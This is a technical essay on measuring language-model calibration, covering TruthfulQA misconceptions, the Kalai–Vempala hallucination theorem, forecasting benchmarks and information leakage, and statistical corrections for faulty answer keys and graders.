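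TruthfulQA contains 817 questions that some people would answer falsely because of a misconception. The researchers tried the first batch on the largest GPT-3 model, dropped the questions it consistently answered correctly and kept 437. They then wrote another 380 without testing them on the model. People marked the answers strictly, counting a claim as false if it is true only within a tradition such as astrology. An answer like "I have no comment" counted as true because it asserts nothing false, so the researchers also recorded whether each answer was informative. The table gives their results for GPT-3 as percentages of all answers.

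| GPT-3 model | True | Informative | True and informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 350 million parameters | 37.0 | 72.7 | 14.2 |
| 1.3 billion | 31.9 | 86.3 | 19.3 |
| 6.7 billion | 23.6 | 95.5 | 19.3 |
| 175 billion | 20.4 | 97.6 | 18.2 |
| 175 billion, prompted to be truthful | 58.1 | 63.3 | 21.4 |

The best result was 58% true answers, compared with 94% for a human participant. The smallest model's answer to what happens if you smash a mirror was "You smash a mirror", while the largest model's answer was seven years of bad luck.

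Lin and colleagues' results suggest that larger models weren't more truthful, but they are weaker evidence for the paper's conclusion that larger models were generally less truthful. Most of the decline in truthfulness in the table comes from larger models making more claims. About a fifth of informative answers were true at every size. Larger models also did worse in a multiple-choice version, but no model did significantly better than guessing.

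That is still unusual, because larger models were more truthful when the researchers changed one to three words of each question to turn it into plain trivia or common sense. Rephrasing the original questions made little difference, so odd wording wasn't the cause. Choosing questions that GPT-3 got wrong lowered its scores, but the GPT-Neo and GPT-J models, which weren't used to choose questions, showed a similar trend. Misconceptions are therefore the most likely explanation.

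People have also disputed TruthfulQA's own labels. One outside researcher saw a true and a false reference answer to each of 100 questions and disagreed with the benchmark about which was true on 7% of them. Another answered 250 questions with internet access and about two minutes for each, and Lin and colleagues, who made the benchmark, marked 6% of the answers false. They suspect that some of the mistakes were the outsiders'. If the disputed 7% of labels were all wrong, correcting them could change a model's ECE by at most 0.07.

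That is small next to the miscalibration that Tian and colleagues measured on these questions in 2023. GPT-4 expressed markedly lower confidence on TruthfulQA than on ordinary factual questions, but not nearly low enough. Its stated percentages had an ECE of 0.350, compared with 0.024 on TriviaQA. Strict marking may explain part of this, because a grading model checked whether each answer was equivalent to a reference answer, and many of these questions, such as the one about smashing a mirror, have true answers that differ in content.

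### Corrections, reliable sources and later models

There is a good case that imitating human text need not lead a model to share human errors. Human text contains corrections as well as mistakes, and TruthfulQA cites a published source for every true answer. A model can also learn which kinds of text are reliable, because this improves its predictions. Suppose 80% of the pages that explain SOS repeat the myth, and the other 20% are reference works that get it right. A model that can't tell which kind of page it is reading does best by predicting the myth with a probability of 80%, for an average loss of 0.50 (using natural logarithms). A model that recognises reference works from their style can bring the loss close to zero. Pretraining therefore favours the second model, and post-training can then teach it to give the answers found in reference works.

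Early evidence for this was weak. The prompt that encouraged GPT-3 to be truthful nearly tripled its share of true answers, mostly because the model gave more noncommittal answers. The share that was both true and informative rose only from 18.2% to 21.4%.

Later models did much better. The 2025 post *new improved multiple choice truthfulqa*, from the TruthfulQA team, reported that Claude 3.5 Sonnet was probably close to human level on a new version with two options per question. It also said that scores now seemed to rise with model size even for base models, and that post-trained models did substantially better than base models of similar general ability. *Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026) likewise describes current models as approaching the human baseline.

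The multiple-choice formats may exaggerate this progress. The benchmark's makers introduced the two-option version after *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) showed that simple rules could in theory get 79.6% on the original multiple-choice test without seeing the questions. They found that nearly all models did better with two options than with more, so models probably hadn't been using clues from the extra options. But the two-option version also contains clues. Namjoo and colleagues trained a simple classifier on six surface features of the answers, such as length and number of negations, and it picked out the true ones with 68.9% accuracy without seeing the questions. Negation was the most useful feature. A question about a misconception often has a true answer that begins with "no", so a model could score well by favoring negative answers.

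Even so, the 2021 results no longer describe the best models, and the opposing argument seems right about famous misconceptions. It is weaker for the errors that matter most here. TruthfulQA's makers recognised every misconception in it and could correct each one from a published source. An answer key's writers missed the errors that remain in it, so corrections of those errors are probably rarer, and a model has had less chance to learn them. TruthfulQA has also been public since 2021, and its makers note that developers may have aimed their post-training at it or at similar questions.

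Post-training reduces the errors a model shares with the answer key only when the people or sources used in training are more accurate than the key. Human raters who believe a popular myth will reward the model for repeating it, just as scoring against a flawed key does.

### What Kalai and Vempala proved

Shared errors come from falsehoods that people repeat often, whereas *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) proves a well-known theorem about facts that people hardly ever mention. The theorem is narrower than the title, which suggests that good calibration forces a model to make false statements, and it uses "calibrated" in a different sense from the one that applies to test answers.

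Kalai and Vempala consider a model that learns from $n$ documents drawn independently from a body of text. Each document contains at most one fact, and everything in the documents is true. The facts are arbitrary, like what a named person had for lunch last Tuesday, so no rule can separate true from false among statements the model hasn't seen. False statements greatly outnumber true ones, and in the simplest version all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. The model then generates text without a prompt.

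In this theorem, calibration compares the model's output with the text. Take all the statements that the model generates with probability $z$. The model is calibrated if their average probability in the text is also $z$:

$$\mathbb{E}[\,p(y) \mid g(y) = z\,] = z$$

where $g(y)$ is the probability that the model generates statement $y$ and $p(y)$ is the probability that a document contains it. A model might say that Paris is the capital of France once in a million statements, because there is so much else to say, and be calibrated in this sense if documents do the same. Asked for the capital of France, it should still be almost 100% confident in "Paris".

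The proof uses an old statistical result, the Good–Turing estimate. If 20% of the training documents contain a fact that appears only once, then about 20% of new documents will contain a fact that the model has never seen. A calibrated model has to give unseen statements about as much probability as they have in the text. It can't tell which of them are true, and nearly all of them are false, so it spends nearly all of that probability on falsehoods. With a probability of at least 99% over possible training sets,

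$$H \geq M - \text{miscalibration} - \frac{300\,|\text{facts}|}{|\text{possible falsehoods}|} - \frac{7}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where $H$ is the share of generated statements that are false and $M$ is the number of facts that appear exactly once, divided by $n$. With a million documents, $M$ of 20%, no miscalibration and a negligible third term, at least 19.3% of the model's statements are false.

The theorem doesn't imply that a model with well-calibrated confidence in its answers must give false ones. A model that always declines to answer never says anything false. This is consistent with the theorem because the model's output looks nothing like the text, which makes it badly miscalibrated. The theorem also gives no statistical reason to expect falsehoods about facts that appear many times or that follow from rules, such as arithmetic. Kalai and Vempala suggest that post-training reduces false statements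 but worsens calibration, and they illustrate this with OpenAI's diagrams for GPT-4. But they acknowledge that those diagrams measure a different kind of calibration, on a multiple-choice test.

Miao and Kearns (2025) tested the relationship in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*. They first trained very simple models, which predict each item from the one before it, on 10,000 facts about films. As the share of facts seen only once rose from 0% to 100%, the share of false statements rose from about 0% to 50%. It stayed well below the share of facts seen once because miscalibration also rose.

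They then fine-tuned small language models on invented biographies and deliberately made them miscalibrated by repeating some of the examples. In the smallest model, repeating 5% of the examples ten times near the end of training cut false statements by about 40%, with little change in how accurately it completed prompts about the same people. In two GPT-2 models, late repetition increased false statements, while early repetition reduced them by 8% to 10%. These experiments support the predicted link between rare facts and false output, but they used small models and tidy facts. Because all the training data were true, the experiments also don't measure how often a model picks up a popular mistake.

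The falsehoods in the theorem are also easier for an evaluator to catch than popular myths, which are much more likely to match an answer key. If a model invents what someone ate for lunch, the invention will almost never match the key, so the evaluator marks it wrong and the calibration score reflects the mistake.

### Why agreement doesn't reveal shared errors

Asking a model the same question repeatedly, an easy way to look for errors, can miss those that are common in its training data. A model that has learned from thousands of pages that SOS stands for "Save Our Ship" may give that wrong answer ten times out of ten.

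Chen, Da and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that most popular uncertainty methods for language models have this weakness. Semantic entropy measures how consistent the sampled answers are, as do methods that use a network of similarities between the answers to estimate how many distinct meanings there are. The researchers extend the argument to methods that ask the model whether its answer is true, because the reply again depends only on what the model has learned.

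Chen and colleagues consider the objection that uncertainty measures are supposed to describe a model's beliefs, so if a model is convinced of something false, a good measure should report high confidence and the fault lies with the model. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) similarly distinguishes an honest system, which says what it believes, from a truthful one, which says what is true. Chen and colleagues accept that measuring belief is useful in research but reply that a safeguard has to separate correct answers from incorrect ones. They also note that researchers already judge these methods by whether they predict correctness.

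Another objection is that consistency predicts correctness well enough, and on average it often does, as on TriviaQA. Chen and colleagues answer that easy cases dominate such averages, while confident and consistent errors do the most harm. The 2023 results for GPT-4 fit their argument. Confidence based on agreement among ten replies had an ECE of only 0.078 on TriviaQA but 0.445 on TruthfulQA, where it was worse than the model's stated confidence.

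They go too far in treating all these methods as forms of clustering. Their main evidence for the self-check is a plot in which one model's internal states separate into high-confidence and low-confidence groups, but any useful measure of confidence would produce that separation. Still, the practical problem they describe is real, and a flawed key makes it worse. When a model consistently gives a false answer that matches the key, the answer counts as a success for the method that measured consistency. Chen and colleagues propose judging methods by how many errors they catch while raising almost no false alarms. With a flawed key, even that test would count a correct warning as a false alarm when the model and the key share the same error.

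Asking several models, like asking several annotators, helps only if their errors are largely independent. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) says that crowds are usually thought to forecast well because their members' errors are partly independent, but language models often make the same errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a test question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, but the vote couldn't identify which one. Choosing models from different providers may not solve the problem, since Hossain and colleagues found that judges from different providers were about as correlated as judges from the same one.

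Adding models can make unanimous agreement less trustworthy. Suppose every model repeats the same myth on 5% of questions. On the rest, each model is right 90% of the time, their errors are independent, and no two models give the same wrong answer. The table shows how often a unanimous answer is false.

| Models that agree | Share of questions with a unanimous answer | Share of those answers that are false |
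|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 14.5% |
| 2 | 82% | 6.1% |
| 5 | 61% | 8.2% |
| 10 | 38% | 13.1% |
| 20 | 17% | 30.2% |

Requiring a second model to agree removes the chance errors. After that, each extra model disagrees with some true answers, which are then lost, but all the models still agree on the myths. A majority vote would avoid this loss, but it could be right on at most 95% of the questions, however many models took part.

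Agreement between a model, other models and the key is weak evidence that an answer is correct when all of them depend on the same text. Disagreement is still useful, because if two models give incompatible answers, at least one is wrong.

### Tests that could expose shared errors

To find shared errors, an evaluator needs labels that don't come from the same sources as the model's mistakes.

An evaluator can write questions on which popular belief is false and research the answers from primary sources. For SOS, the primary source is the radio regulations that introduced the signal. The evaluator could also pair each question with an ordinary one of similar form, as Lin and colleagues did with their edited versions, and compare calibration on the two sets. If a model's accuracy is 20 points lower on the misconceptions than on the ordinary questions but its confidence is only five points lower,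 it is 15 points more overconfident on the misconceptions.

The questions should be new, and the evaluator shouldn't select them because a model got them wrong, since that would exaggerate overconfidence. Some should concern surprising beliefs that are true, so that a model isn't rewarded for habitually denying claims. To check for other clues to the right answer, the evaluator can follow Namjoo and colleagues, who repeatedly removed the answer pairs that most revealed which answer was true. This cut the two-option TruthfulQA from 790 pairs to 476, after which the six surface features barely separated true answers from false ones, with an AUROC of 0.528. A test built this way can show that a model is prone to popular errors, but not how many of those errors are in another benchmark's key.

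The key can also come from a measurement or a proof. Chen and colleagues recommend that any uncertainty method first pass tests with calculated answers, such as SALT. Popular opinion can't affect a calculated key, but calculation covers few of the subjects on which people hold myths. Measurement covers some of the others. For example, the largest GPT-3 model said that a penny dropped from the top of the Empire State Building would kill you if it hit you. An experiment with a penny in a wind tunnel can test that claim without relying on anyone's account.

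For longer answers, Chen and colleagues suggest splitting the text into single claims and checking each with theorem provers, databases and search engines. A theorem prover doesn't depend on popular belief, but search engines return text written by people, which can reintroduce the shared error.

Evaluators can also score contested questions separately. Suppose that in the example with 1,000 answers, reputable sources contradict each other on 100 questions, which include 40 of the 50 shared errors. Specialists who recheck those 100 keys against primary evidence would find all 40, whereas rechecking 100 random questions would find about five. Correcting the 40 keys lowers the model's apparent accuracy from 90% to 86%, close to the true 85%.

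The evaluator has to use the sources to identify the contested questions, because comparing the model's answers with the key won't reveal errors they share. The separate score is useful only after the recheck. Under the original key, those 40 false answers count as correct, so the model may look well calibrated on the questions where it is most overconfident. The recheck would still miss the other ten errors, because no source has yet contradicted the popular answer to those questions.

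## Facts settled after the model has answered

One way to keep a popular mistake out of the answer key is to ask about something that nobody knows yet. If a model answers in July and the fact emerges in August, neither the model's answer nor the key can have been copied from the training text. The model may still make the same wrong prediction as everyone else, but it will be marked wrong once the outcome is known. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) describes a film whose opening takings fell short of the published forecasts. The models had found those forecasts and mostly followed them, so they were wrong too, although a key based on the same forecasts would have marked them right.

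### One question, from wording to score

Forecasters resolve a question by settling its answer once the outcome is known. Wang and colleagues built FABench, a set of 287 yes-or-no questions posed as of 1 July 2026. One asks whether the first estimate of UK economic growth in the second quarter of 2026 will exceed 0.6%, the first estimate for the first quarter. It is resolved using the Office for National Statistics release of 13 August.

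Statisticians often revise growth figures, so the question specifies the first estimate. Growth of exactly 0.6% counts as a "no", because it doesn't exceed the threshold. A fixed rule determined that threshold from figures published before 1 July, so nobody could choose it to suit the outcome. The quarter had ended by then, but the first estimate wasn't public yet.

Suppose an AI agent researches the question using only pages published before 1 July and gives a 30% probability of "yes". If the estimate is 0.7%, the outcome is 1 and the squared error is (0.3 − 1)², or 0.49. If the estimate is 0.5%, the outcome is 0 and the squared error is 0.09. For ECE, the probability of "yes" replaces confidence in the model's own answer, and the share of questions that resolved "yes" replaces accuracy.

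A calibration score can be badly wrong if it treats a model's confidence in its own answer as confidence in "yes". In a 2025 paper also called *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Lukas Nel tested five models on 300 questions from Kalshi, a prediction market where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. GPT-5.2 had the worst ECE, 0.395. The prompt asked for the model's confidence that the answer was "yes", and GPT-5.2 gave a figure below 50% only once. Yet it got 65% of the questions right when only 40% resolved "yes", so it must often have answered "no" and stated its confidence in that answer. The scoring then treated that figure as confidence in "yes". GPT-5.2's average confidence was 80%, so it was actually overconfident by about 15 points. The result is therefore poor evidence for the paper's conclusion that extended reasoning harms calibration.

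### How much a set of outcomes can show

A single event can refute only a forecast of 0% or 100%. If a calibrated forecaster makes 100 independent forecasts at 70%, the share that come true has a standard error of about 4.6 percentage points, so between about 61 and 79 will come true in 95% of such tests. A result of 65 would be weak evidence of overconfidence.

In smaller groups, chance can produce large gaps. *Winning by Peeking* (2026) compared prices with outcomes for 178 contracts on Polymarket, another prediction market. In one group of 33 contracts, the prices implied a 25% chance, but only 12% of the events happened. That gap is only 1.7 standard errors, and it was the largest among ten groups, so it could be due to chance.

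The same noise inflates ECE. If a perfectly calibrated forecaster answered 287 questions, with forecasts spread evenly over ten groups, chance alone would produce an ECE of about 0.06. On FABench, GPT-6 Astra scored 0.058 and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.110. GPT-6 Astra could therefore be close to perfectly calibrated, while the figure for Claude Opus 5.5 is too high to be a plausible accident. (The noise is smaller if most forecasts are near 0% or 100%.)

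Linked events give less information than the same number of independent ones. If the outcomes of 100 forecasts have a pairwise correlation of 0.1, the formula for correlated judges makes them equivalent to about nine independent ones, and the standard error rises from 4.6 points to 15. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) give the example of forecasts made in September 2024 about American politics in 2025. Many of the outcomes depended on who won the presidential election. A model that assumed one winner throughout could outscore a calibrated model that allowed for both, if it guessed correctly. When many models are compared, the top scorer may simply be one that made a lucky guess. The researchers recommend testing over several separate periods, with a different forecast date for each.

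In an extreme case, 100 questions can all depend on a single event. Paleka and colleagues give the example of asking, for each of 100 cardinals, whether he will become pope. A forecaster who gives each cardinal a 1% chance is perfectly calibrated. Suppose another forecaster gives five front-runners 10% each and the rest 0.5% each, and one of the five wins. The second forecaster looks worse calibrated, because one in five of the 10% forecasts came true, but has a better Brier score (0.0085 compared with 0.0099) and was more useful.

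### How later information gets in

The cleanest test is to record the model's forecasts about open questions and wait for the outcomes, but that can take months. Many researchers therefore backtest, which means they ask about events that have already been settled and try to limit the model to information from before the outcome was known. FABench works this way. Paleka and colleagues show how easily later information can still reach the model.

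Testing only on questions that have already been settled can reveal some of the answers. Suppose a test in 2025 includes a question from 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. A forecaster who knows the date of the test can deduce that the answer is "no", because she would have turned 100 in 2026 and a "yes" could not have been settled yet. Similarly, if the question "Will Sudan experience a civil war before 2036?" has already been settled, the answer must be "yes". At least 3.8% of the questions in one data set had been settled early like this. Testers can avoid the problem by using only questions for which every possible answer could have been verified by the date of the test.

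Search engines can also leak later information, because even when a page is old, its current ranking can reveal that it later became important. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" and asked for pages from before 2020, the top results were about American politics, although the date became associated with politics only in 2021. One of the results had a false date. A search for "wuhan" limited to pages from before December 2018 prominently returned the city's Institute of Virology, which became internationally famous only during the pandemic.

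In *ForecastGym*, Tao, Li and Fan (2026) saved what search services returned while prediction-market questions were open, then repeated the searches for 60 of the questions after they had resolved. Although the new searches were filtered to earlier dates, a language model judged that their results all but stated the outcome for 43% of questions with one service, 60% with another and 92% with a third. It also flagged the saved results for 10% of questions, partly because of false alarms. Gemini 3.8 Flash had a Brier score of 0.224 with the saved evidence, but 0.137 and 0.080 with filtered results from the two services that revealed outcomes most often.

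Leaks can hide miscalibration as well as raise accuracy. If the outcomes of a fifth of the questions leak to a model and it answers those correctly with near certainty, its overall ECE will be about 0.08 when its ECE on the rest is 0.10.

A model may also have learned the outcome in training. Developers publish a cutoff date for each model's knowledge, but only as a guide for users. One version of GPT-4o had a stated cutoff of October 2023 and answered that it had no information about a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that November. When Paleka and colleagues told it that its cutoff was November, it gave the correct date, though this may have been a guess based on newspaper reports from October about a possible meeting. The model's release date is a safer limit than its stated cutoff.

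Even a clean test may be a poor guide to forecasting in general. Paleka and colleagues counted 6,402 questions in ForecastBench, a widely used live benchmark, and found that half came from one database of armed conflicts and followed a few templates. Prediction-market questions are skewed towards sport, cryptocurrency and American politics.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

Prophet Arena, a live benchmark based on Kalshi, is the largest of these calibration tests. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) reports results for 1,367 events that had resolved by 11 October 2025. The table compares these results with those from the newer tests.

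| Test | Questions | Models | Market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prophet Arena, to October 2025 | 1,367 events, 76% sport | ECE of 0.041 to 0.067 for five selected models | ECE of 0.069 |
| FABench, July 2026 (backtest) | 287 | ECE of 0.058 for GPT-6 Astra, 0.110 for Claude Opus 5.5 | not reported |
| ForecastGym, September 2026 | 144 | average of four models about as well calibrated as the market | same |

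Prophet Arena gave the models the market prices before they forecast, so some of their calibration may have come from the traders. ForecastGym withheld the prices. The average of its four models' forecasts was still as well calibrated as the market, but only about half as good at distinguishing events that happened from events that didn't. The models' Brier scores ranged from 0.217 to 0.244, worse than the market's 0.176. Individual models can also be much less well calibrated than their average. Events to which Claude Sonnet 5 gave a chance of about 5% happened 38% of the time.

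Training on outcomes improves calibration. *Do Your Own Research* (2026) trained a small open model on about 2,100 forecasting questions. The model's calibration error fell from 0.099 to 0.065 when it was given the market price, and from 0.170 to 0.103 when it had neither the price nor a search tool.

Comparisons with people mostly measure overall accuracy, which combines calibration with the ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones. ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. But the human forecasts dated from 2024. The institute's earlier *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* explained that the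 original human sample and the latest models had no questions in common, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment for question difficulty.

The forecasting platform Metaculus asked people and AI systems the same questions and hid the human forecasts from the systems. On 99 questions in early 2026, a team of AI forecasters scored 1.25 points below ten professionals, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.87 below to 2.37 above. The AI team was 20 points behind in the previous comparison. In September, AI systems came first, second and fifth in the platform's seasonal cup, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. The best systems now match or beat top human forecasters on ordinary questions, but these rankings don't show which side is better calibrated.

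### When people dispute the outcome

Even when the outcome of an event is clear, it may be recorded incorrectly. Paleka and colleagues note that Polymarket has repeatedly resolved questions mistakenly or controversially, and that one automatic method got 1% to 5% of resolutions wrong. As with false answers in an answer key, error rates of 1% and 5% could shift ECE by at most 0.01 and 0.05, respectively. The best models in Prophet Arena had an ECE of only about 0.04, so even a few wrong resolutions matter.

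When a question is vaguely worded, a forecaster has to predict how it will be interpreted as well as what will happen. FABench includes the Polymarket question "Will GPT-6 be released by September 30, 2026?" Suppose a forecaster is 95% sure of a limited preview by then, but only 60% sure of a general release. Unless the rules say whether a preview counts, the right probability depends on how the platform will interpret "released".

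Evaluators usually leave out disputed questions, as Tao and colleagues did in ForecastGym. This avoids arbitrary labels, but it also removes cases in which a model may have been overconfident about a messy situation. Evaluators could report how many questions they dropped and recalculate the score with each one resolved either way.

### Market prices before resolution

Some questions take years to resolve, so evaluators may use a market price as a temporary label. If a contract pays $1 when an event happens and trades at 40 cents, the price implies a probability of about 40%. If the market is accurate, comparing forecasts with its prices gives quick results that don't depend on the luck of individual outcomes, but the score still measures agreement with traders rather than with what happened.

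Suppose the market prices an event at 40% and its true chance is 60%. The squared difference from the price is zero for a model that copies it and 0.04 for a model that correctly forecasts 60%. Over many such events, the copying model would have an average Brier score of 0.28 against the outcomes and the correct model 0.24, so scoring against the price ranks the worse forecaster higher. As with experts, a model that copies the market exactly is as well calibrated as the market.

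Giving models a market price can also inflate scores based on real outcomes. ForecastBench shows its participants a market price from ten days before their forecasts are due. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis from August, compared 527 sets of forecasts with the prices shown. After correction for the number of tests, 442 were significantly less accurate than the price and none was significantly more accurate. On an index where a constant forecast of 50% scores 50 and perfect forecasts score 100, the benchmark's baseline models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Submitting the price as the forecast would have scored 70.9. A good score on these questions may therefore reflect the traders' knowledge more than the model's.

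Comparisons between models and markets also need prices from the right date. A closing price includes news that the model never saw, so *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* used the last price before each model's training cutoff. When nobody had traded by then, it used the market's opening value, which is 50% by default. Beating that default shows little, because it isn't a human forecast.

### Answers that expire

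Some facts change after they are settled. "Joe Biden" was the correct answer to "Who is the president of the United States?" on 19 January 2025 and the wrong one a day later. If the question has no date, the same answer can be right or wrong depending on the date the evaluator assumes.

The right confidence also depends on the date. Suppose an office has a 20% chance of changing hands each year, and a model's information is two years old. Even if the model is certain who held the office then, it should be only 64% confident (0.8 × 0.8) that the same person holds it now. But if the answer key is as old as the model's training text, 100% confidence would look perfectly calibrated.

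In *When Benchmarks Age*, Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025) checked five popular benchmarks for outdated answers. For example, one answer key still gave China as the most populous country, although India had overtaken it. They selected questions whose answers can change and used an automatic search to find the answers as of July 2025. The search results differed from the answer key on 24% of these questions in Natural Questions, 28% in SelfAware, 37% in both TriviaQA and TruthfulQA, and 64% in BoolQ.

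Those figures are probably too high. When people checked a sample of 105 search results, about one in ten was wrong. The BoolQ figure is especially hard to believe because BoolQ questions are yes-or-no, so even random answers would disagree with the key only about half the time.

Outdated keys can cause correct answers to be marked wrong. GPT-4o mini gave the search's answer instead of the key's on 17% to 24% of the changeable questions, depending on the benchmark. A model with older knowledge can score higher with the same keys by repeating outdated answers. In 70% of the combinations of model and benchmark, the models agreed with the search more often than with the key, so an outdated key usually made them look less accurate and therefore more overconfident.

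BoolQ also shows why the date should be stated. Each of its questions comes with a passage, and when Jiang and colleagues included the passage, models gave more outdated answers. The old answer is correct if the task is to answer from the passage, but wrong if the task is to describe the world today.

Evaluators can put a date in the question, as Guan and colleagues did with medical guidelines, or keep a history of answers instead of a single label. *Mitigating Temporal Misalignment by Discarding Outdated Facts* (2023) used questions annotated with the answer as of 2021, the previous answer, and the dates when each became true. Evaluators can use this history to tell an outdated answer from one that was never correct.

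### Questions that nobody will settle

Forecasting benchmarks can include only questions that someone will be able to settle, usually within weeks or months. If someone asks how a policy would affect crime and the government never adopts it, no outcome will show whether the forecast was right. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that about a year ago, AI systems did significantly worse on such conditional questions, and that researchers are still working on a better test.

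Some evidence suggests that calibration learned from forecasting carries over to other tasks. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained models on questions generated from news reports and found that their calibration also improved on popular benchmarks outside forecasting. But those benchmarks rely on answer keys, so the result can't show whether the models became less confident in wrong answers that a key mistakenly lists as correct.

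Calibration can also fail badly in a specialised field. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) asked a leading model to estimate its chance of solving each of 87 open problems in geometry. Its estimates averaged 62%, but it solved only nine problems (10%). The estimates still tended to be higher for the problems it solved than for the others, with an AUROC of 0.71.

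A model that is well calibrated on elections and economic data may not be well calibrated on history, medicine or contested science. Economic forecasters see their mistakes every quarter and can learn from them. A historian who is wrong about a medieval king's motives may never find a document that proves it, and a false medical belief can last for decades before a trial overturns it. A model can learn from past forecasts how often confident predictions about inflation fail, but there is no comparable record for confident claims about the king's motives.

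## Recovering true calibration from imperfect labels

For most questions, no later event will reveal the correct answer, so evaluators have to work with an answer key that is partly wrong. If they know roughly how many of its labels are wrong, they can bound the true calibration error. With more information about the mistakes, they can estimate it.

### Limits that need no assumptions

If each question has one true answer, the true accuracy in a confidence group differs from the apparent accuracy by at most the share of the group's questions with wrong answer keys. If the grader also makes mistakes, the difference is at most the share of the group's answers that get the wrong mark.

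The table applies this limit to an invented model with a reported ECE of 0.048.

| Share of answers | Confidence | Apparent accuracy | False keys | Possible true accuracy | Possible gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | 88% | 4% | 84% to 92% | 3 to 11 points |
| 30% | 75% | 72% | 6% | 66% to 78% | 0 to 9 points |
| 20% | 45% | 47% | 10% | 37% to 57% | 0 to 12 points |

Weighting the gaps by the size of each group gives a true ECE between 0.015 and 0.106. An evaluator who knew only the overall error rate of 5.8% would get a range from 0 to 0.106. The separate rates also show that the model is overconfident by at least three points on its most confident answers, wherever the false keys fall. (Chance variation would widen all these ranges a little.)

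A range this wide usually can't show which of two models is better calibrated. To narrow it, the evaluator needs to know how often the grader rejects true answers and how often it accepts false ones.

### Correcting for known error rates

When a grader accepts false answers with probability $a$ and true ones with probability $b$, a group with true accuracy $A$ has an observed accuracy of $bA + a(1-A)$. Solving for $A$ gives

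$$A = \frac{\text{observed} - a}{b - a}$$

If $a$ is 0.02, $b$ is 0.92 and the grader accepts 83% of the answers, true accuracy is 0.81 / 0.90, or 90%. A model that gave these answers with 90% confidence is calibrated, although the raw marks make it look overconfident by seven percentage points.

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models that grade answers. In one of the paper's examples, the grader accepts 30% of false answers and rejects 10% of true ones, so the raw marks overstate true accuracy when it is below 75% and understate it when it is above. This grader would make a perfectly calibrated model look underconfident at low confidence and overconfident at high confidence. Grading errors alone can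 therefore make a reliability diagram too flat.

The evaluator can use the same $a$ and $b$ in every confidence group, even though the groups differ in accuracy. Lee and colleagues show that the correction still works when the share of true answers differs between the hand-checked sample and the test, as long as the grader's error rates are the same in both.

Dividing by $b - a$ also magnifies chance errors. In the example above, 1,000 answers give a 95% margin of about 2.6 points on the corrected accuracy if the evaluator knows $a$ and $b$ exactly. If the evaluator estimated them by checking 200 true and 200 false answers, the margin is about 4.6 points. Almost all of the increase comes from uncertainty about $b$, because 90% of the answers in the group are true. Dividing the same 400 checks into 350 true answers and 50 false ones gives a margin of 3.9 points. Lee and colleagues recommend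 using a small pilot sample of each kind to decide how to divide the remaining checks.

Penso uses a simpler version for labels that are wrong at random. It needs only the share of wrong labels, $\varepsilon$, and the number of options, $k$, because $a = \varepsilon/(k-1)$ and $b = 1-\varepsilon$. On four-option questions with 5% wrong labels, it corrects an apparent accuracy of 85.7% to 90%. But a single error rate can't describe a grader with a strong bias, such as exact matching, which rejects many correct answers but accepts almost no wrong ones.

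Penso used the correction to fit temperatures for medical image classifiers, after estimating the pattern of label errors during training. On the skin images with 5% wrong labels, ECE was 0.041 after fitting to the raw labels and 0.013 after the corrected fit. On colon tissue images with 20% wrong labels, ECE was 0.034 before any adjustment, 0.125 after fitting to the raw labels and 0.026 after the corrected fit.

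The correction made calibration worse on a set of chest X-rays with 5% wrong labels, giving an ECE of 0.129, compared with 0.057 for the raw labels. The true error rates would have given 0.043, so the problem was the estimated error rates. More than 60% of the X-rays showed no disease, and Penso notes that the error rates can't be estimated reliably when the classes are so unbalanced. Without the healthy X-rays, the corrected fit was again better than the raw one.

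### Estimating error rates from repeated marks

Hanada and Futami show how to estimate $a$ and $b$ without any true labels if several people or programs have labeled the same items. With three or more labelers, they use Dawid and Skene's 1979 statistical model.

Suppose three graders mark 1,000 answers, of which 800 are true. Each grader accepts 90% of the true answers and 10% of the false ones, and their mistakes are independent. The table shows the expected counts, rounded to whole numbers.

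| Graders who accept the answer | True answers | False answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 583 | 0 | 583 |
| 2 | 194 | 5 | 200 |
| 1 | 22 | 49 | 70 |
| 0 | 1 | 146 | 147 |

The evaluator sees only the totals, but can infer how accurate the graders are from how often they agree, provided they make independent mistakes. In that case, they can agree more often than chance only because they are responding to the same truth.

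Three graders can produce eight patterns of marks, and the shares of these patterns give seven independent numbers. That is just enough to solve for the seven unknowns, which are the share of true answers and each grader's $a$ and $b$. Two graders give only three numbers for five unknowns. In that case, Hanada and Futami split the items into a low-confidence and a high-confidence group, which gives six numbers for six unknowns.

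The one remaining ambiguity is that the same totals would arise if only 200 answers were true and all the graders were usually wrong. The evaluator has to rule this out by assuming that at least one grader accepts true answers more often than false ones.

A program starts with guesses for the graders' error rates and uses them to calculate how likely each answer is to be true, given its marks. It then re-estimates the error rates from those probabilities and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing. In the example, an answer that two graders accept has a 97% chance of being true, and an answer that only one accepts has a 31% chance.

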